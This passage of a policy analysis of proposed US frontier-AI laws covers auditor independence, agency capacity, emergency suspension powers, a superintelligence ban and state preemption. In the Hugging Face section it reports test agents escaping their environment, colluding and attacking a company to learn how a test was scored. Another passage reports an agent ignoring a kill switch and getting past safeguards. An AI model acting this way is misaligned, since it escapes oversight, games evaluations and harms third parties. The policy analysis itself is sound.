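These changes are hard to assess without the legal wording. Trahan had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes either, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new House majority could pass the bill without Republican votes, but the Senate probably could not, so the loss of its Republican co-author might outweigh the benefits of the changes.

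### Can developers pay their own auditors?

Under the July bill, developers choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient auditor. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of the high ratings proved badly wrong.

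Under the bill, a developer and the compliance auditor it hires may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Licensed auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. An auditor would lose its licence if it approved a company whose models turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, provided officials can tell afterwards that an approval was wrong. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

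Experimental evidence suggests that audits work better when the audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

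This supports having the government assign evaluators, as in Trahan's November outline, but the comparison is imperfect. A second pollution inspector can check the first because there is a legal limit and an instrument to measure pollution, while frontier AI has neither. Random assignment also does little if only two or three organizations are qualified, and much depends on who pays the assigned evaluators. The Trump administration has considered another way to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In July, Bloomberg reported that it might create an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises US brokers using fees from the whole industry. Such a body does not depend on any single company, though it may still be too friendly to the industry that funds it.

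Independence can also conflict with expertise, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them from auditing, but a loose one would let developers' friends judge the developers' work.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private auditors lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would instead give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, or 60 in some cases, to examine each covered model before release. His objection is stronger for weapons risks, where the most useful comparison may be classified, than for checking whether a company follows its own safety rules. The two approaches are compatible, and a government that tests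 models itself would also be better at judging private auditors.

### Why auditors need an expert agency

Licensing auditors requires technical knowledge. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every part of an auditor's plan adequate, including its tests and methods, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. The Under Secretary also reviews incident reports, settles disputes over redactions and can order extra assessments. An office without experts would have to rely on the auditors' own claims for most of this, so the government would be certifying work it could not check.

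CAISI is the obvious source of this expertise. It already tests frontier models under agreements with developers, as the AI Security Institute does in Britain. The June draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and had it write voluntary security standards, test models, monitor AI progress and license auditors. OpenAI also asked for a stronger CAISI in its policy blueprint that month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision.

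CAISI is small for such a role. Its current appropriation is $15 million a year, and the June draft authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Assuming an expert costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the current budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing, while $100 million would pay for 200 and leave $40 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate funding bill.

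A larger budget alone would not solve CAISI's hiring problem, because most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a fixed scale whose highest salaries are far below what frontier developers offer experienced researchers. The June draft would have let CAISI hire critical technical experts more easily and pay them above that scale. CAISI probably still could not have matched the developers' salaries, but it might have attracted people who want to work on safety and could not otherwise afford the pay cut.

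The official summary of the July bill lists neither the budget nor the special pay. In the bill's text, the registration fees on large developers cover only the cost of the register. The sponsors may have expected to fund the new office through another bill, but as introduced, the FRONTIER Act gives the office a demanding job without the means to do it. Trahan's office has argued that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the developers. That may be true of testing, but the government would still need officials who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

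The new system would also be slow to start. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, licensing rules would be due at the end of December. If the first auditor got its licence three months later, very large developers would have until the end of March 2029 to hire an auditor. The first report might not arrive until September 2029, more than two years after the signing. The developers' deadline runs from the day the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with room for a client, so an administration that opposed the audits could delay them for years by licensing nobody.

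A smaller step would be to give CAISI more access now. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are developing their successors. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review. This would not need a new licensing system, but it would give CAISI more work and make its budget more important.

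### The White House Accord

The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

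*'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. The accord's advantage is speed, since companies can hire auditors without waiting for Congress or a licensing office. It may also help supporters of a law, because companies that have accepted outside audits in principle will find it harder to call them unworkable.

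Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, so he knows the problem of auditors who depend on their clients. But he cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, and the next president could drop the arrangement.

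### Whether informed officials act better

The weakest premise is that better information leads to better decisions. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use. It lifted the controls completely by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls and that a legal technology company sued.

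The Institute for Law & AI argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI. If that is right, earlier disclosure and a proper procedure would have led to a calmer decision. But officials could also respond to a steady flow of alarming reports with more improvised orders, so the episode is better evidence for clear legal procedures than for disclosure alone.

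Officials may also fail to act on information they have. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce did not restrict Megaspeed until November 2026, after the story became a scandal, though a spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The same department would receive the incident reports and license the auditors.

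The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by sending information to several places. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and audit findings, and could sue developers themselves. Trahan's office argued for this in June, writing that the federal government should not be "a single point of failure". The public would also see redacted audits. Congress would get much less, because the Under Secretary's yearly incident report would be anonymised and the first would not be due until 1 January 2028. Moran's bill would have Commerce tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

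Congress would also need someone who could understand the information it received. Responsibility for AI is now so scattered that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors split it into separate bills to avoid this, and by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House.

The joint committee that Marsh recommends would have expert staff and could question developers in private. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed the idea but lost the race for Senate Democratic leader to Schumer, who has not said whether he supports it. The House could create a select committee on its own. Such committees can often investigate but not send bills to a vote. That arrangement would let the standing committees keep their jurisdiction over legislation, which might soften their opposition.

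House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties. Its chairs, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Moran, want it to respond quickly when AI systems fail, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A caucus has no subpoena power, so a developer could refuse to answer its questions.

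## Government powers to halt or ban frontier development

Officials who learn from an audit or incident report that a model is dangerous also need the legal power to act. Congress could let them approve models before training or release, order developers to correct faults, suspend models in an emergency, or enforce a permanent ban on some kinds of AI. If a release needs approval, the developer must satisfy the government before releasing the model. If the government can only suspend models, the developer can carry on until officials have enough evidence to stop it.

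### The main proposals

OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government then became much more worried about overregulation. The incidents of summer 2026 revived interest in government powers to halt development. Two of the proposals below, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were both introduced in the House on 23 July 2026.

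| Proposal | Main power | Who decides | Trigger | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Testing as a condition of release | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Ordinary lawsuit against the agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Correction and suspension | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court in Washington |
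| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Emergency suspension | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Hearing at Commerce, then federal district court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Emergency suspension | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent danger of harm on the same scale | The judge rules before any suspension |
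| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Permanent ban, plus a temporary pause | Congress, then a new agency | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to overthrow the government | Depends on the final text |

The last two proposals are at an earlier stage than the others. Anthropic has shared an early, private draft of its proposal with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it in mid-September among bills not yet formally introduced.

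On 19 November Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office released an outline of bipartisan safety legislation by her, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It is not in the table because it has no statutory wording to compare. Like the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch and Hawley-Blumenthal bills will lapse on 3 January unless they become law first.

### Approval before training or release

Requiring approval before release can prevent harm that a later order could only limit. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a model above the compute threshold. The programme would examine the model's training data and weights, attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and make outside evaluations easier, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. The results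 would also help the Energy Secretary design a permanent evaluation system.

The developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. Officials could therefore find that a model was dangerous and still lack the power to keep it off the market. OpenAI's June policy blueprint has a similar gap. It would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

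Any approval system needs a rule for what happens when officials miss a deadline. If a late decision counts as approval, developers have a reason to submit models when reviewers are busy. If it counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing. The developer could sue, but a lawsuit may take months, and by then a competitor might have released a better model.

Approval before training is harder still, because there is no model to test. Officials would have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. Developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a training permit would make more sense as a check on security and monitoring than as a forecast of the model's abilities.

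The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement for the bill's register. The statement covers owners and contact details, and the bill gives the government no grounds for refusing it, so the register is only a little like a training permit. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, or about $55 million a day.

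### Orders to correct a fault

A correction order can leave a model in use while the developer fixes it. The developer might have to cut off some users, disable one capability or move customers to an older version. Because such an order is less disruptive than a shutdown, officials can reasonably issue it on weaker evidence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the clearest attempt to create this power. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, shut it down or cut off its users. In writing them, it would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, and the risk that intervening could disrupt critical infrastructure. After an incident, the Secretary could order any action proportionate to the danger. The company would carry out the order, because Homeland Security would have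 no switch of its own, and officials would check compliance.

A company may be unable to obey an order to halt, so it matters that the technical ability is required in advance. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards, so staff had to stop it manually.

The FRONTIER Act grants no separate power to order a correction and leaves the rules on corrective action to later regulations. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order only if there is a catastrophic risk, and the order must describe a fix if one is possible. Until the regulations exist, officials could do little about a serious fault that fell short of an emergency.

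In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune negotiated with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over filling this gap with a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

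A correction order is much easier to justify if the law already defines a fault, because an official can cite the standard that a developer broke instead of first arguing about what the developer should have done. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and other organizations asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to companies. They called this a minimum requirement for any federal law (ARI, 2026).

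### Emergency suspension

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model quickly. In the House version, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, or to restrict it only for certain users or purposes. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by renaming the model.

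The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. If both sides used all the time they had, the case would proceed as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
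| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing at Commerce |
| 40 | The Secretary rules on the application |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order replaces it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

The developer can challenge a final order in court, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer might never be able to bring an ordinary legal challenge. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a single six-week suspension could still do a lot of damage.

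The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A model that poses such a risk today could therefore qualify, even if nobody expected a disaster this year.

Anthropic's draft is stricter. Business Today, citing Politico, reports that the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. An outside evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other agency could act alone.

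Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident had occurred. A company would have 48 hours to petition against an order, and the petition would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a suspension could last indefinitely if the court did not intervene.

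The Kill Switch Act's penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion is about $55 million a day, so a company might profit from ignoring an order and paying the fine. The FRONTIER Act's fine is smaller, at $10 million a day for each violation, but people who deliberately broke an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. Prison is probably a better deterrent for executives whose companies can afford the fine.

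### A permanent ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban a type of AI system rather than a particular model that officials had found dangerous. It defines superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. MeriTalk reports that the ban would extend to dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and that a new cabinet-level agency would regulate advanced AI.

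The case for a ban is that a superintelligence might leave nobody able to issue an emergency order. AI developers take the danger seriously too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That is one person's guess, but few governments would knowingly allow a private project with a similar risk.

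The definition is the proposal's main weakness. Today's frontier models already match people on many tasks, so the first part might ban products that millions of people use. The second part is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence. US courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the bill would need a more precise definition, perhaps one based on compute or specific test results.

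The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a review process. This could take years, since even the much simpler FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors, might take more than two years to produce a first report. A ban in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue, so the bill directs the US government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

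### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these powers might work in practice. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing. According to Anadolu Agency, agents running on these models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a narrow test objective. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

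OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. An emergency order has to name a developer, and until 20 July officials would not have known which one to name. None of the emergency powers could have interrupted the attack, although an order could have prevented a second one.

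Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 23 July if it counted as a loss of control. The Secretary of Commerce could have acted on the public announcement two days earlier. The Secretary would have had to find that further use of the models created a material risk of $1 billion in damage, whether or not the attack itself had caused that much. A preliminary finding seems possible, since hundreds of agents had just attacked a company without instructions to do so. The finding would have been harder to defend in a final order if OpenAI had fixed its test environment by then.

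The Kill Switch Act might not have applied. It counts loss of control as an incident only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped. That argument works for red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by excluding only tests that stay inside their intended environment. If the Act had applied, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have made the finding, and OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 August.

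Anthropic's draft would probably not have led to a suspension. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage was imminent, and Business Today notes that no recent incident had caused anything close to that. Requiring approval before release would not have helped much either, because one of the models was unreleased and the break-in happened during an internal test. A training permit might have helped if it required secure test environments. The Sanders-Casar pause would have prevented the incident if it had already stopped OpenAI from developing the unreleased model and testing either model, but it would also have stopped much harmless work.

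### What existing law allows

Trump said in September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate technology companies, according to Reuters. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, however, finds that several laws could cover parts of the problem but that no combination of them would create a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI.

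The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry, as Biden did with his reporting requirement. For national defence, the president can also allocate materials and services and order companies to put certain contracts first. In theory, the government could reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. The Institute considers this unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during Covid the government used the power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict an industry. The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so an order now would depend on a later extension.

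The government has used only one of these tools, export rules, to take a frontier model off the market. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic such a letter about its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

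That order worked within hours, but export rules are a poor way to control development. They restrict who receives a technology, so American staff could have continued to train and use the models. The rules also generally do not cover software published without restrictions, which excludes most open-weight models. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would not have stopped American employees from running the Hugging Face test again.

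The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This power might help to cut off a foreign customer, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in an American data centre with American staff. The act also exempts trade in information, which would give a developer another argument in court.

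The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation with an emergency procedure, which would be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as preventing foreign espionage. A court would then have to decide how much the restriction was really motivated by catastrophic risk.

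### Arguments over stop powers

Officials might suspend a model that is not dangerous. Commerce issued the June order in response to reports that users could bypass Anthropic's safety controls. Anthropic called the problem minor and common to other models, and Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The government never published its evidence, so the public cannot judge whether it had a good reason to suspend a large company's best products.

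The opposite mistake could be much more expensive. A 45-day suspension of all OpenAI's products would cost the company about $2.5 billion if its revenue were running at $20 billion a year:

$20 billion × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.5 billion

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the suspension pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points. The real threshold is higher because the suspension also harms customers, and no official can measure the risk this precisely. But the comparison supports short suspensions on incomplete evidence, as long as officials must have better evidence to extend them.

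Delay is a stronger objection to requiring government approval of models than to letting officials suspend them. Under an approval requirement, every model would wait for a decision, including the safe ones, and the office making the decision would compete with AI companies for staff. The usual remedies, a deadline and more funding, would help, but a complicated evaluation may take longer than Congress allows. An emergency power delays only the models that officials choose to stop, though requiring a judge's consent could slow an urgent suspension. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so under Anthropic's draft, gathering enough evidence might cause more of the delay than the judge would.

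Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Anthropic's draft is an obvious reason for concern, because the company would be helping to decide how hard it should be to suspend developers, possibly including itself. Licensing could also protect established developers from smaller competitors that cannot afford the process. Supporters reply that their bills exempt small companies. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology.

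That exemption would let a well-funded laboratory with no products build something dangerous without being covered. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by applying its emergency powers to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Private auditors do not solve the problem of capture while developers choose and pay them, and ARI argues that they can never replace government authority.

The danger of abuse is more serious, and there is already some reason to worry about it. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. When Commerce singled out the company's models in June, some observers suspected the government was targeting it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). There is no public proof of that motive, but secrecy made the suspicion hard to dismiss. A president could use the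 same kind of power to punish a company for refusing a contract or supporting the other party.

Officials already have power they can abuse, so a good statute could reduce the danger of abuse. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders. Its main weakness is that it allows 45 days without ordinary court review. Congress could let the Secretary act immediately but require a judge to approve the order within a week or two. This would keep most of the FRONTIER Act's speed and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

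Stopping a model also means losing the benefits it would have brought to medicine, science and ordinary work. AP reports that Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market and has resisted anything that might hinder it. An emergency order limits the loss because it can cover only the dangerous uses and must end when the danger does. An approval requirement delays the benefits of every model, but most of those benefits would still arrive. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence, although narrower systems could still do useful work. Such a ban therefore needs much stronger evidence than a six-week suspension, either that superintelligence would be catastrophic or that nobody could learn to build it safely.

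## Federal preemption of state AI laws

If Congress requires audits or lets officials stop a model, it must also decide what happens to state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can state in the statute that it preempts state law, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company cannot obey both.

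### Ceilings, floors and the line between development and use

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules than federal law, while a federal ceiling does not. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a state could still require reports within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. A moratorium is harsher than either because it bars state rules without putting federal ones in their place.

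Congress can also preempt some kinds of law and leave others alone. One common proposal would let only the federal government regulate how models are developed, while leaving states to regulate how models are used. The reasoning is that a company trains a model once for the whole country, while a state can decide how its own landlords or hospitals use it.

The line between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development is hard to draw in practice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of chatbot laws. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public looks like regulation of use, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, its lawyers could argue that the rule regulates development.

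### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers had to start registering in November. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and by July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were listing SB 315 among state statutes.

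The three laws are very similar. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on large developers, broadly those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all developers of covered models must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The main differences are as follows.

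| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

State AI laws already affect companies nationwide, although their fines, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are small for the richest developers. A developer cannot easily train one model for Californians and another for everyone else, and a safety framework describes how the whole company works. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline has also met California's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so they would find it hard to avoid the state's laws.

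### The attempts to preempt them

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have covered most state laws that limit or regulate AI, including laws on automated decisions that have little to do with frontier models. Its supporters offered a five-year version as a compromise, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents.

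Trump and leading congressional Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Members of both parties resisted, and the final text, released in December 2025, left it out, as MeriTalk reported. Trump said there must be "only One Rulebook" and promised an executive order.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

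Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), disputes the administration's authority to override state AI laws. He is probably right that only Congress can bar these laws as a class. Since the *Loper Bright* decision, courts would not defer to the Commission's theory.

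The administration can discourage state laws without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill with public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A state House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, though the letter may not have been the only reason.

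The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act differed by offering federal duties in exchange for preemption. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI and their general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. The draft would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated media.

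The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, dropped the distinction between development and use. It would instead stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. California's training-data law would probably remain in force, since it is not about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections might too, because they are not clearly in any of the three areas.

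The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would not affect the three state laws, or any obligation that the bill does not contain. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at statutes like the three frontier laws, which supports the second reading, but a court might give more weight to the wording than to a sponsor's summary.

In the outline she released on 19 November, Trahan changed the clause so that federal law would set a floor. State laws that protect people more would remain in force, and federal law would override weaker ones. As of early December, the change was only a proposal.

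A federal floor needs a way to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult even when the laws are similar. Suppose the revision keeps July's thresholds for the yearly compliance audit (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years). A company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not federal law. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same periods would need one only under federal law. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down Illinois's audit rule, while a court that asked whether the rule protects anyone the federal law misses would uphold it.

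### What each side wants from a deal

Technology companies want a single set of rules, and safety advocates want duties that bind developers everywhere. Each side can make it hard for the other to get a law passed. Given the filibuster and Trump's veto power, a bill that industry and the administration both oppose will probably fail. In a Democratic Congress, a bill that the majority sees as too favorable to industry may never reach a vote.

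The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes a Republican bill that makes the same trade. It would require large developers to manage catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, and it would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage that risk. Some conservatives reject any such deal, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

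Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much preemption to accept. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling". His group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* calls the July bill an improvement but objects to its preemption clause. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the July bill, which has a narrower ceiling, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

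Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The 2025 moratorium fails this test because it offered no protection. The July bill does much better, since it matches New York's reporting deadline and adds licensed auditors, which no state yet requires.

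Trahan's floor might satisfy most of these critics, but it gives industry less, and Obernolte has yet to agree to it. A floor might still lead to nearly uniform rules if the federal duties were strong enough that few states wanted to add to them. Companies cannot count on that after the November elections, in which Democrats reached 30 governorships and won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

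### The case for uniformity

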